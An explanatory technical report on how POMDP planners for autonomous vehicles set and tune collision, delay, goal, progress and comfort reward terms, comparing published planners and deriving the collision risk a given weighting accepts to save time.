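# Reward functions in POMDP planners for autonomous vehicles: how collision, goal and delay terms are set and tuned

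## How a POMDP planner drives and what its reward function decides

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for making decisions step by step with only partial information about the state of the world. It suits driving because a car's sensors can measure where other road users are and how fast they move, but not what they intend to do. A POMDP planner controls one car, called the ego vehicle. For each action the car could take, the planner simulates many possible futures, gives each a single score, and picks the action with the best average score. The reward function computes this score. It usually subtracts points for collisions and delay and adds points for progress and arrival, so it determines how much delay the planner will accept to reduce the risk of a collision.

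In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) explain the need for a POMDP planner with the example of a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement. The car can accelerate and pass her if she stays there, but it should slow down and yield if she steps off the kerb. Suppose the car's software gives a probability of 0.51 that she will stay and 0.49 that she will cross. These probabilities are the planner's belief, which is its distribution over the possible true states.

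A system that acts on the likelier guess accelerates. A moment later the pedestrian turns towards the road, and the belief shifts to 0.35 and 0.65. The car brakes, but it is now going too fast to stop in time. The estimate of 0.51 may have been accurate, but the system made the mistake of treating it as a certainty and ignoring that better information was about to arrive.

A planner instead compares the expected scores of its options. In this example with invented numbers, a collision loses 1,000 points and each second of delay loses 1. Accelerating loses nothing if the pedestrian stays, but if she crosses, the car hits her one time in five, so the expected score is 0.49 × 0.2 × (−1,000) = −98. Stopping at once delays the car six seconds whatever she does, for a score of −6. Easing off delays it two seconds if she stays. If she crosses, the car is going slowly enough to stop, and the delay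 is six seconds. The expected score is 0.51 × (−2) + 0.49 × (−6), or about −4, so the planner eases off. This scores better than stopping at once only because the car will observe the pedestrian again before it has to commit to stopping or continuing.

### Belief, return and value

Formally, a POMDP consists of seven things, which Bai and colleagues write as (S, A, Z, T, O, R, γ):

- S is the set of possible states. A state includes everyone's position and speed, and also the hidden part, such as where a pedestrian is heading.
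- A is the set of actions, for instance accelerate, hold speed and decelerate.
- Z is the set of observations that the sensors can deliver.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the car takes action a.
- O(s′, a, z) is the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further they lie in the future.

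Notation varies. *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections* (Kollarčík and Hanzálek, 2024) uses O for the observations and Z for their probabilities.

Planners also differ in which variable they treat as hidden. Kollarčík and Hanzálek use the path another car intends to take through the junction. Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, track whether another car is holding its speed or changing it. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *BoT-Drive*, infer both a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a driving style, such as the driver's preferred speed.

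After each action and each new observation, the planner revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, z) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum over all the states s that the world might have been in gives the probability of arriving in s′ before the new sensor reading is considered. The factor O raises or lowers that probability according to how well s′ explains the reading, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the kerb example, the shift from 0.49 to 0.65 requires a reading about 1.9 times as likely from a pedestrian who will cross as from one who will stay (calculated from the two beliefs, not a figure in the paper). Fairly weak evidence is therefore enough to change which outcome is more likely.

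A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every belief. Its value at belief b is the expected return:

V(b, π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ · R(s₁, a₁) + γ² · R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expression inside the brackets is the return of one possible future, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. E is the average over all the futures that the belief and the two probability models allow. Collisions, delay and arrival all enter the same sum, so the planner can trade them against each other.

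To choose its next move the planner needs the value of a single action at the present belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(z | b, a) · V(b′)

The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the car might be in. The second runs over everything the car might observe next. Each observation z leads to its own revised belief b′, and V(b′) is the value of acting as well as possible from there. The best action at b is the one with the highest Q. The second sum makes the planner hedge without a separate rule for caution. The best continuation may depend on what the car observes, such as braking if she turns and driving on if she doesn't, so keeping both continuations open raises an action's Q.

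### Searching with samples

No car can compute Q exactly in traffic. The futures form a tree that branches on every action and every observation, and the planner of Bai and colleagues, with three actions and a search up to 90 steps deep, had about 10³¹ possible observations at each step. Planners therefore estimate Q from a sample of futures. An online planner does this afresh, from the current belief, at every time step:

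1. It draws a state from the belief. In the kerb example, about half the draws contain a pedestrian who is going to cross.
2. It simulates. It tries an action, moves everyone forward with the transition model, generates an observation, notes the reward, and carries on until it reaches the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead.
3. It averages. The estimate of Q(b, a) is the mean return of all the simulated runs that took action a at belief b.
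4. It acts and replans. The car carries out only the first action of the best plan, reads its sensors, updates the belief and begins again.

Three solvers recur in the driving literature. Bouton and colleagues applied POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) to turns at a T-junction. POMCP builds a tree of action-and-observation histories and runs more simulations of the actions that have scored well so far. Bai and colleagues used DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree), which draws a limited number of random scenarios and keeps only the branches they reach. Kollarčík and Hanzálek used ABT (adaptive belief tree), which reuses the relevant parts of the tree at the next time step.

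The choice of solver and its settings can alter the driving even when the reward function stays the same. Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston (2025), in *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, tested several planners on the same 60 simulated crossings, using a reward with a safety term and an efficiency term. POMCP avoided collisions in about 98% of runs and DESPOT in 93%, compared with 62% for a set of fixed traffic rules. The two POMDP solvers differed by about three crossings, and POMCP searched deeper (six steps against four), so the result doesn't rank the algorithms. Still, it means that a collision in testing doesn't prove the penalty was badly chosen.

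### What the reward function settles

A reward function specifies what matters to the designer. It is separate from the prediction model, which covers what is likely to happen, and from the solver, which looks for a good plan. Bai and colleagues make part of this distinction when they call modelling pedestrians and choosing the car's action related but orthogonal issues.

The separation matters in practice because engineers need different evidence to set each part. They can check a prediction model against recorded traffic, and they can measure sensor noise. In *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017) suggest calibrating and testing the vehicle's own sensors to obtain the observation probabilities. Engineers can't use sensor logs to determine how many seconds of delay are justified to avoid a given risk to a pedestrian, and people disagree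 about the answer. Bouton and colleagues list accident risk, crossing time, passenger comfort and disturbance to other traffic as competing objectives, and say their relative importance varies by driver.

If the collision penalty in the kerb example is 10 points instead of 1,000, accelerating scores 0.49 × 0.2 × (−10), or about −1, while easing off still scores about −4. The car therefore speeds up, even though the pedestrian, the belief, the predictions and the search are unchanged.

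Only the ratios between the reward terms affect which action the planner chooses. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant k also multiplies every return, and every average of returns, by k, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. A collision penalty of 1,000 with a delay penalty of 1 per second describes the same preferences as a collision penalty of 10,000 with a delay penalty of 10 per second. A collision penalty quoted without the other terms is therefore weak evidence of how cautious a planner is.

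Adding a constant to the reward, however, can change how the car drives. One extra point per second would cancel the delay penalty in the example, leaving the car no reason to hurry. More generally, an extra reward at every step favours longer trips whenever the car's actions affect how long the trip takes.

The scaling rule holds for the best policy, but not necessarily for the policy that a search finds in limited time. POMCP and ABT decide which action to simulate next by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions to the current estimate of Q. The size of that bonus depends on an exploration constant, which Bouton and colleagues set to 20 and which is in the same units as the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by ten without changing the constant makes the bonus ten times smaller relative to the rewards. The search then explores less and, with a limited number of simulations, may choose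 a different action.

Reinforcement learning also uses reward functions and is easy to confuse with planning. A POMDP planner receives a ready-made model and reward function and computes returns from them, whereas a reinforcement learner adjusts a policy over many trials according to the rewards it receives, then drives with the learned policy. Techno-Science's *Autonomous driving* describes a recent case in which a simulated car learned from penalties for collisions and needless manoeuvres and from a reward for efficient progress. It collided in 0.1% of runs in the reference scenario, compared with 0.7% to 2.7% for four other learning methods.

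If the designers of that car changed the collision penalty, they would have to train it again, whereas an online planner would apply the new penalty at its next decision. Both approaches still require someone to choose the reward values, and a badly chosen ratio between them can lead to poor driving in either case. A third approach, behavioural cloning, copies recorded human driving and needs no reward function, but Bouton and colleagues consider it unlikely to do better than the drivers it copies.

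### POMDP planners on real vehicles

Bai and colleagues ran their planner on a converted Yamaha golf cart in a busy plaza, about 70 by 60 metres, on the campus of the National University of Singapore. The POMDP planner controlled only the speed, while a separate path planner steered. The reward function covered closeness to pedestrians, arrival, slow driving and changes of speed. The speed planner made a new decision three times a second and considered at most the six nearest pedestrians. The cart's safety did not depend on the collision penalty alone, because the cart went no faster than 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, and a separate emergency brake came on when anyone got within half a metre.

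In one run, similar to the kerb example, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. The cart slowed down even though standing still was already his most likely intention, because the probability that he would walk on was still substantial. Once the planner's belief about his intention had settled, the cart accelerated past him.

Bai and colleagues measured the benefit in simulation because real crowds don't move the same way in every trial. They ran more than 10,000 trials that played back recorded pedestrian movements, and counted a near miss whenever the cart came within half a metre of someone at more than 1 metre per second.

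| | POMDP planner | Reactive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss fraction | 0.0043 | 0.0192 |
| Average time to destination | 38.6 s | 48.4 s |

The planner was both safer and faster than the reactive controller. Changing the weights could not have achieved both gains for a controller that already made the best use of its information. But the comparison was an easy one for the planner, because the reactive controller set its speed from the distance to the nearest pedestrian and, by the paper's own account, relied on a very weak model. The recorded pedestrians also could not react to the cart.

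The clearest case of POMDP decisions on public roads is a working prototype supported by Nissan, which Wray and colleagues described in 2017. Its method, MODIA, sets up a small POMDP for each vehicle or pedestrian that the car has to deal with, instead of one large POMDP for the whole junction. Each small POMDP selects stop, edge forward or go, and the car takes the most cautious of the selected actions. A single POMDP for a four-way stop with three other cars would have had 640,000 states, while the three small ones had 795 in total. The software solved each small POMDP in advance in under a minute, so the prototype looked up its policies on the road instead of computing them while driving. The paper illustrates the road tests with a four-way stop, but its timings come from six simulated junctions. In those simulations, MODIA avoided every potential incident and always finished sooner than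 a baseline that waited for everyone else to clear the junction.

It is unclear whether Nissan's current cars still use any of this. Automotive Dive reported that a Nissan minivan drove through central Yokohama in March 2025 with no safety driver on board, and that the company aimed to offer services by 2027, but the report does not identify the planning method. In August 2025, Nissan also obtained a US patent, *Learning constraints over beliefs in autonomous vehicle operations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Witwicki, 2025), on a method that uses demonstrations by users. One of its inventors, Stefan Witwicki, is a co-author of the MODIA paper. This suggests that research on beliefs is continuing, but companies patent many methods that they never use on the road.

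Newer research planners are faster and more general, but not necessarily closer to use on real roads. Jin and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, built a DESPOT-based planner that looks up to nine seconds ahead and can replan ten times a second. They tested it in simulation on scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded urban driving. On one set of scenes, its collision rate was 0.81%, against 2.15% for the strongest other planner in the comparison. On a harder set, the rates were 4.41% and 4.78%.

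No company appears to have stated publicly that a POMDP planner drives its production vehicles. The closest example is the system of May Mobility, an American robotaxi developer, which uses a method called multi-policy decision making (MPDM). Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues, including the company's later chief executive Edwin Olson, tested MPDM in simulation and in real-world experiments. According to May Mobility's *Autonomy at Scale* (2023), the software evaluates 6 to 12 driving policies at a time by simulating hundreds of futures in which other road users behave differently, and repeats this five times a second. If it can't predict whether a pedestrian will cross or loiter at the kerb, it looks for an action that is safe in either case.

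This closely resembles the four steps of online search. The difference, Jin and colleagues explain, is that MPDM does not update its belief about other road users within the simulated futures. They argue that this can make it too conservative and prevents it from making moves to gain information, such as drifting slightly towards a lane to find out whether another driver will yield.

The method is in commercial use. Tech Brew (2025) described a ride in Ann Arbor with nobody behind the wheel, during which the car waited for a truck to finish its job and move. Announcing a fifth-generation system, May Mobility (2026) said the software still runs hundreds of simulations every 200 milliseconds, each up to ten seconds long, and now tests strategies from deep learning alongside its older ones. By November the company claimed more than 600,000 commercial rides and operation without a safety driver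 at three sites, according to *VW ID. Buzz* (2026), an article on the German site ecomento.

By May Mobility's account, its software also filters policies instead of choosing by a weighted sum. It discards any policy that leads to a collision or a close call in some plausible future, then picks the remaining policy that makes the most comfortable progress. It therefore never accepts a plausible collision to save time. Much then depends on which futures count as plausible. Under the 2023 paper's test, another road user's action must be physically possible and consistent with how that person or vehicle has moved over the past few seconds. Engineers who decide how strict to make this test are making much the same judgement as a POMDP designer who sets a collision penalty.

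## The terms of the reward and the values published planners give them

At every step of a simulated future, a planner adds several terms together to get one reward. Most of the terms in published driving planners are of five kinds:

- A collision penalty is a negative reward for hitting something or, in some planners, for coming closer to it than a set distance.
- A goal reward is a one-off positive reward for reaching the destination or completing the manoeuvre.
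- A delay cost is a fixed negative reward at every time step until the vehicle reaches the goal.
- A progress term depends on how far or how fast the vehicle moves during the step. It can be a reward for distance covered or a penalty for driving below the desired speed.
- A comfort penalty is a negative reward for the action itself, such as braking, accelerating or changing lanes.

In any one step, a delay penalty is the same for a vehicle waiting at a junction as for one driving through it, whereas a progress term scores them differently. Over a whole trip, the two terms often have the same effect.

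The table gives the reward terms of seven planners published between 2015 and 2024, three of which have not appeared earlier in this report. *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) steers a simulated vehicle through crowds of pedestrians, using neural networks to guide the search. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) applies the same approach to dense traffic of cars, trucks, motorcycles and pedestrians. *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (Liu, 2024) plans for a car that can request sensor data from the vehicle ahead. In the formulas, v is the speed of the ego vehicle and vmax is its top speed. "Not given" marks a value the paper omits, and some cells show only the form of a term.

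| Planner | Collision | Delay or progress, per step | Arrival | Comfort | Time step and discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2015 | Very large, within a set distance of a pedestrian; size not given | (v − vmax)/vmax | Large; size not given | Small, per speed change; size not given | 3 decisions a second; discount not given |
| Bouton and colleagues, 2017 | −2,000 | −4.98 to −5.02, depending on the action | +100 | Only the differences between actions | 0.25 s; discount not given |
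| Cai and colleagues, 2019 | −1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 per speed change | 3 decisions a second; simulated step and discount not given |
| Cai and Hsu, 2021 | −1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | 4 × (v − vmax)/vmax | None | −0.1 per deceleration, −4 per lane change | 3 decisions a second; simulated step and discount not given |
| Kollarčík and Hanzálek, 2024 | −10,000 | −100 × shortfall from desired speed, squared if under 1 m/s or if speeding | None | −1 × acceleration² | Discount 1 |
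| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | Cubic in speed | Linear in deviation from desired speed | Penalty that grows with deviation from the goal lane | Constant per lane change | 0.2 s simulation step |
| Liu, 2024 | High; size not given | +k × v/vmax; k not given | Positive; size not given | Small, per speed change; size not given | 2 decisions a second; discount not given |

The numbers in one column can't be compared directly, because only the ratios within a row affect the driving and because the steps differ in length. The delay penalty used by Bouton and colleagues is about 20 points a second. The one used by Cai and colleagues is 0.3 points a second if their simulated steps are as long as the interval between decisions, which the paper doesn't specify. Five of the seven papers also omit the discount factor, so another team could copy the listed rewards and still build a planner that makes different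 trade-offs.

Kollarčík and Hanzálek based their design on a planner that Hubmann and colleagues published in 2018. They adopted its simple model of vehicle motion and its way of reducing a junction to a set of possible paths. Tiwari and colleagues used safety and efficiency terms of the same general kind in 2025.

### What triggers a collision penalty

Kollarčík and Hanzálek draw a rectangle around each vehicle and apply the penalty when the ego vehicle's rectangle overlaps another. Neither this penalty nor the 2,000-point penalty used by Bouton and colleagues varies with speed. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fixed collision penalty as the simplest way to express safety in a reward, but object that it makes a minor bump at low speed as bad as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They argue that the review's criticisms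 also apply to objective functions in conventional planning software.

A fixed penalty also gives the planner no reason to brake once a crash is certain. Suppose a car with the weights of Kollarčík and Hanzálek is travelling at its desired speed and will hit something whatever it does. Braking at 2 metres per second squared subtracts 4 points for comfort, plus some for the lost speed. The crash subtracts 10,000 either way, so the car scores best by not braking. In real traffic a crash is seldom certain, and braking usually makes it less likely, so the planner would normally still brake. But if two manoeuvres are equally likely to end in a collision, a fixed penalty doesn't favour the one with the gentler impact.

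Bai and colleagues apply the collision penalty whenever a pedestrian comes within a small distance of their golf cart, even without contact. The size of the penalty doesn't depend on the cart's speed, so it is the same when a person brushes past the stationary cart as when the cart almost runs someone over. Their safety measure in simulation was more lenient, counting a near miss only when the cart was moving faster than 1 metre per second.

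Near misses also last longer than collisions, so the designer has to decide whether to penalize each one once or at every time step. If the planner uses three steps a second and penalizes every step, a pedestrian who walks close beside the vehicle for three seconds adds the same total penalty as nine pedestrians who each come close for a single step.

Abouelazm and colleagues favour measuring danger by time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if they kept their current speed and course. Cars in a slow queue are close together without being in danger, whereas a short time to collision nearly always calls for an immediate response. The review recommends combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, because a collision penalty alone gives a near miss the same score as passing at a safe distance.

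This argument is weaker for a POMDP planner than for a reinforcement learner. A learner that passes close to a pedestrian without hitting her gets a reward for only that one outcome. A planner simulates many outcomes, and if she steps out in some of them, the average score already reflects the danger of passing close. Adding a near-miss penalty counts part of that risk twice. The penalty can still be useful if the prediction model is unreliable, if the search draws too few samples to include rare events, or if the designer wants to avoid frightening pedestrians.

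Cai and Hsu used both kinds of reward in one system. Their planner has only the collision penalty, but in one version they also trained a guiding network by reinforcement learning, and for that purpose collision penalties were too large and too rare. At each step, the network received this reward instead:

r = 0.05 · v/vmax − 0.025 · [lane change] − 1/(9t²)

The bracket equals 1 during a lane change and 0 otherwise, and t is the time to collision in seconds. At top speed, the danger penalty cancels the speed reward when t is about 1.5 seconds and is 20 times the speed reward when t is a third of a second (both calculated from the formula). The network and the planner it guides therefore score the same traffic somewhat differently.

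### Penalties that grow with speed

The collision penalty of Cai and colleagues depends on how fast the ego vehicle is going:

r = −1,000 × (v² + 0.5)

With v in metres per second, the collision penalty is 500 points at a standstill, 1,500 at 1 m/s, 9,500 at 3 m/s and 36,500 at 6 m/s. The vehicle in the 2021 version has a top speed of 6 m/s, about 22 km/h.

The squared term has a physical basis because a vehicle's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed. It makes braking worthwhile even when the planner can't avoid the crash. Slowing from 6 to 3 metres per second before impact reduces the penalty by 27,000 points. The incentive is strongest at high speed, where slowing from 6 to 5 reduces the penalty by 11,000 points, compared with 1,000 for slowing from 1 to a standstill.

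The formula also trades off the speed of a collision against its probability. A 1% chance of a collision at 6 metres per second, a 3.8% chance at 3 metres per second and a 73% chance at a standstill all have an expected penalty of about 365 points (calculated from the formula). A stationary vehicle does little harm to a pedestrian who walks into it, so the last figure is less alarming than it looks. Without the constant 0.5, a planner would incur no collision penalty for stopping where people were about to bump into the vehicle.

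The formula omits the other party's speed. If the ego vehicle is doing 6 metres per second and touches the back of a car doing 5.5, the penalty is 36,500 points, although their relative speed is only 0.5 metres per second. If a truck hits the stationary ego vehicle at 10 metres per second, the penalty is 500. The omission matters little among pedestrians, because the vehicle's own speed accounts for most of the impact. It matters much more in traffic that includes trucks and buses, for which Cai and Hsu kept the formula unchanged.

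The obvious fix is to replace v with the closing speed, the speed at which the two parties approach each other. The penalty would then fall to 750 points in the first example and rise to 100,500 in the second, even though the truck driver caused the second crash. The increase is reasonable if the penalty is meant to measure harm, since the ego vehicle should get out of the truck's way if it can. A designer who wants to measure only the harm the ego vehicle causes has some reason to keep the original formula.

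The penalty also does not depend on who or what the vehicle hits. In the 2021 version, a collision with a cyclist counts the same as one with a wall. Abouelazm and colleagues describe driving rewards that set different penalties for different kinds of road user, and others that use the damage calculated by a simulator. They consider damage extremely difficult to calculate outside simulation. A multiplier for each type of road user would be simple to add to a planner that already tracks what is around it. But someone would have to choose the multipliers, and the planner would apply the wrong one whenever the perception system misclassified a road user.

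Jin and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the cube of speed. Doubling the speed multiplies a purely cubic penalty by eight and a quadratic one by four. The difference is modest at walking pace and large at urban driving speeds. A cubic penalty therefore favours slowing down early more strongly, but it gives low-speed collisions less weight relative to fast ones.

### Goal rewards and delay costs

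A planner can do without a goal reward. Cai and colleagues list one but set it to zero. Reaching the destination still improves the vehicle's total reward, because the delay cost stops when it arrives.

A goal reward can affect the planner's choice when the vehicle arrives in some of the futures being compared but not in others. If it arrives in all of them and the planner doesn't discount, the reward adds the same amount to each and can't affect the choice. In Bouton and colleagues' planner, the vehicle receives 100 points for crossing the junction, which offsets only 20 steps, or five seconds, of delay. A right turn took 10.6 seconds on average, or about 43 steps, so the delay penalty was about 213 points and a typical successful crossing returned about −113 without discounting. The negative total doesn't make waiting the better choice, because waiting for the same time without crossing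 would have returned about −213.

The goal reward also increases the effective penalty for a collision. If a crash ends the trip, the vehicle loses the goal reward as well as incurring the collision penalty, so in this planner crashing scores 2,100 points less than arriving at the same moment, rather than 2,000. But a crash also spares the vehicle any further delay penalties. With 40 steps still to go, those would total 200 points, so crashing would be only 1,900 points worse than driving on and arriving safely.

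Bouton and colleagues vary the delay penalty slightly with the action: 4.98 points for accelerating, 4.99 for holding speed, 5.00 for moderate braking and 5.02 for strong braking. They say the differences are meant to favour forward motion. Braking strongly instead of accelerating for one step adds 0.04 points to the penalty, the same as two thousandths of a second of delay.

Such small differences can matter because the search looks only 15 steps ahead, or 3.75 seconds. If the vehicle cannot reach the far side of the junction in that time, every simulated future without a collision loses about 75 points for delay, whether the vehicle waits or moves off. The small differences between the actions then determine which of these futures scores highest.

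On longer drives, a one-off reward at the destination is of little use to a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead. Jin and colleagues instead penalise the vehicle for being away from the lane it will need, and the penalty grows exponentially with its distance from that lane. This gives the planner a measure of task completion within its nine-second horizon.

### Progress terms

The usual progress term compares the vehicle's speed with a target. Kollarčík and Hanzálek calculate the target from the road, taking whichever is lower: the speed limit or the speed at which the sideways acceleration in the bend reaches an acceptable maximum. If Δv is the target minus the actual speed, the term is:

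r = −100 · Δv if Δv is at least 1 m/s, and −100 · Δv² otherwise

The two parts meet at a Δv of 1 metre per second, where both give −100. The penalty for small deviations is light, at only 4 points for driving 0.2 metres per second too slowly. The second part also covers speeding, where Δv is negative, so driving 3 metres per second too fast loses 900 points a step, compared with 300 for driving 3 metres per second too slowly. Standing still where the target is 10 metres per second loses 1,000 points a step, so ten such steps lose as many points as a crash.

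In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that rewards with a target speed often use a fixed one, typically based on the speed limit, and ignore traffic and weather. In a dense crowd or heavy rain, such a reward penalises the vehicle for driving as slowly as a careful driver would. They also warn that when the reward is for speed or distance covered, a vehicle earns it even by driving away from its destination. Measuring the straight-line distance to the goal doesn't solve this, since roads seldom run straight there, so they prefer to reward progress along the route. Planners that control only the speed along a fixed path, such as those of Bai and colleagues and Kollarčík and Hanzálek, avoid the problem because any forward movement is progress along the route.

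### Why a speed penalty is a delay cost

Bai and colleagues give their vehicle a reward of (v − vmax)/vmax at each step. This is 0 at top speed, −0.5 at half speed and −1 at a standstill. Although the term depends on speed, over a completed trip it has the same effect as a delay penalty.

Suppose that the path has length L, each step lasts Δt seconds, and the vehicle arrives after N steps with speeds v₁, v₂, …, v_N. The distances covered in the steps must add up to the length of the path:

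(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) · Δt = L

Without discounting, the speed penalties add up to:

Σ (vᵢ − vmax)/vmax = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)/vmax − N = L/(vmax · Δt) − N

The first part of the result, L/(vmax · Δt), is the number of steps the trip would take at top speed throughout, which is fixed however the vehicle drives. The total penalty is therefore a constant minus the actual number of steps, so it ranks completed trips exactly as a delay penalty of 1 per step would.

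On a 60-metre path, with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and three steps a second, a vehicle at top speed takes 40 seconds, or 120 steps, and its speed penalty is zero. A 50-second trip takes 150 steps. The vehicle may have driven at top speed and stopped for ten seconds, with a penalty of 1 point at each of 30 steps, or driven at 1.2 metres per second throughout, with a penalty of 0.2 points at each of 150 steps. The total is −30 in both cases. A delay penalty of 1 point per step would give −150 for the 50-second trip and −120 for the 40-second trip, which is the same difference of 30 points.

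A designer who uses both terms therefore counts delay twice. With a speed penalty of weight w and a delay penalty of c per step, each extra step lowers the total reward by w + c. Adding a delay penalty of 1 to the reward of Bai and colleagues would double the penalty for each extra step and so halve the weight of a collision relative to delay, even though the collision penalty stayed the same. A goal reward can have a similar effect, because discounting makes a later arrival worth less. Bai and colleagues combine a speed penalty with a large discounted goal reward, so their reward function already penalizes delay in two ways.

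The two planners that share a collision formula penalize delay differently. Cai and colleagues subtracted 0.1 per step. Cai and Hsu replaced this with 4 × (v − vmax)/vmax, which over a completed trip of fixed length is equivalent to subtracting 4 per step. If the simulated steps are equally long, the newer planner gives delay 40 times as much weight relative to collisions, so it accepts more collision risk to save the same amount of time. Comparing their driving results wouldn't isolate the effect of this change, because the two planners drove in different traffic.

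Liu replaces the speed penalty with a reward, k · v/vmax. With k equal to 1, this is the formula of Bai and colleagues plus 1 point per step. The extra point removes the incentive to arrive early. A slower vehicle receives less reward per step but over more steps, so the speed rewards for a completed trip of length L always add up to L/(vmax · Δt). Any incentive to arrive early must come from discounting or from a horizon that ends before the trip does.

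The derivation depends on several conditions, and planners often break them:

- The trip must be complete. If the search stops after a fixed number of steps and no future has arrived, a delay cost gives every future the same score, while a speed penalty favours those that have covered more ground. This makes a speed penalty useful to planners with short horizons, such as the five steps of Kollarčík and Hanzálek. With a plain delay cost, the planner needs an estimate of how much of the trip remains. Cai and colleagues get this from a neural network that predicts the value of the rest of the drive.
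- The path must have a fixed length. A speed penalty charges nothing for a detour at top speed, however long, whereas a delay cost charges for every second of it. The difference is relevant to Cai and Hsu, whose planner chooses lanes as well as speed.
- The desired speed must be constant. In the planner of Kollarčík and Hanzálek it falls in bends, so standing still for one step costs 1,000 points on a stretch with a target of 10 metres per second but only 400 where the target is 4. The price of a second's wait depends on where the vehicle waits.
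- The planner must not discount. With discounting, a second lost early in the trip costs more than a second lost near the end.

### Comfort penalties

Most of the planners in the table penalise changes of speed. A constant penalty per action is the same for gentle and hard braking, which doesn't matter if the vehicle has only one braking strength. This is the case in the planner of Bai and colleagues, where the vehicle can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, decelerate at the same rate, or hold its speed. Kollarčík and Hanzálek allow braking at 1 or 2 metres per second squared and penalise the square of the acceleration, so the penalty is 1 point for gentle braking and 4 points for hard braking.

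The effect of a comfort penalty depends on its size relative to the delay penalty. Cai and colleagues penalize each speed change and each time step by 0.1 points, so slowing down and speeding up again carries the same penalty as two steps of delay. Cai and Hsu kept the 0.1 penalty for decelerations and dropped it for accelerations. Their penalty for a step of delay is 4, forty times as large, so the deceleration penalty can do little more than break ties. Their lane-change penalty is also 4. Assuming a simulated step lasts a third of a second, changing lanes is worthwhile if it saves more than that.

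Abouelazm and colleagues found that nine of the works they reviewed had no comfort term. They also note that a penalty for hard braking can conflict with safety. The conflict is slight with the weights in the table. Even an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared would incur a penalty of only 64 points a step under Kollarčík and Hanzálek's formula, compared with 10,000 for a crash. The conflict would become a problem if a designer raised the comfort weight to reduce jerky driving without comparing it with the collision penalty.

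Jerky driving may come from the planner's search rather than its reward. Cai and colleagues ran two planners with nearly the same reward, only one of which used neural networks to guide its search. The guided planner slowed down 18 times per drive on average, compared with 54 for the unguided one. It failed to reach the goal within two minutes in 0.2% of drives, while the unguided planner failed in about 23%.

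### Terms that guide the planner

The unguided planner in that comparison had one additional term, a reward for staying near a path computed in advance. Cai and colleagues added it to get reasonable behaviour within the 0.3 seconds available for each search. The term is an example of reward shaping, because it rewards a way of driving that has no value in itself. Such a term can help a weak search, but it also makes the planner less likely to leave the path when leaving it would be better.

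Liu adds terms for gathering information. The car receives a constant penalty, representing communication overhead, whenever it requests sensor data from the vehicle ahead. It receives a reward for the request when that vehicle behaves unusually or the time to collision falls below a threshold. These rewards serve to guide the planner. A POMDP planner already accounts for how information improves later decisions, so in principle it would request useful data without them, but in practice a limited search may miss that benefit. If the rewards are larger than the penalty, however, the car will request data in those situations even when the answer can't change what it does.

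Tracking the terms separately makes such side effects easier to find. Cai and Hsu split the value of each plan into expected collision penalties and everything else, but still chose actions by the total. They split it because a neural network learns two smooth quantities more easily than one that jumps near a crash. The same split would let an engineer check whether a vehicle is waiting because the planner predicts a collision or because some smaller term lowers the value of moving.

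## How much collision risk a reward function accepts to save time

The collision and delay penalties together determine how much collision risk a planner accepts to save time. Suppose a car at a junction can wait for a long gap in the traffic or go now through a shorter one. Going now saves a few seconds but makes a collision slightly more likely. The indifference probability is the added risk at which the two options have the same expected return. The planner goes if it estimates the added risk to be lower than this, and waits if higher.

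### Deriving the indifference probability

Let C be the collision penalty, G the goal reward and c the delay cost per second, all written as positive numbers of points. Assume for now that the planner doesn't discount, that waiting carries no risk, and that a collision ends the trip. A car that waits arrives after T seconds, with a return of

G − c · T

A car that goes now arrives t seconds sooner with probability 1 − p. With probability p it crashes instead, k seconds from now. Its expected return is

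(1 − p) · (G − c · (T − t)) + p · (−C − c · k)

The two returns are equal when

p = c · t / (C + G − c · r)

where r = T − t − k is the number of seconds of travel that the crash cuts short. On a short manoeuvre, c · r is usually small compared with C + G, which leaves

p ≈ c · t / (C + G)

The highest collision risk the planner will accept to save time equals the value of the time saved divided by how much worse it is to crash than to arrive. Doubling the delay penalty doubles this risk, and doubling the collision penalty roughly halves it.

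The short formula leaves out several things:

- A crash spares the car the rest of its delay, so the planner accepts slightly more risk than the formula gives.
- Waiting can be dangerous too, for example if another driver runs into the stationary car. In that case p is the difference between the two collision probabilities.
- Comfort penalties also enter the comparison, and so does any change in the collision penalty with speed.
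- Discounting and a short horizon change how much a later crash or arrival counts.
- The planner compares its own estimate of the risk with p. If its prediction model puts a true risk of 1% at 0.1%, the car takes ten times the risk that the designer meant to allow.

A designer can also choose the acceptable risk first and solve for the collision penalty, C = c · t/p − G. With a delay penalty of 20 points a second and a goal reward of 100, accepting at most a one-in-a-million risk of collision to save a second requires a collision penalty of about 20 million points.

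### Published weights as risk per second

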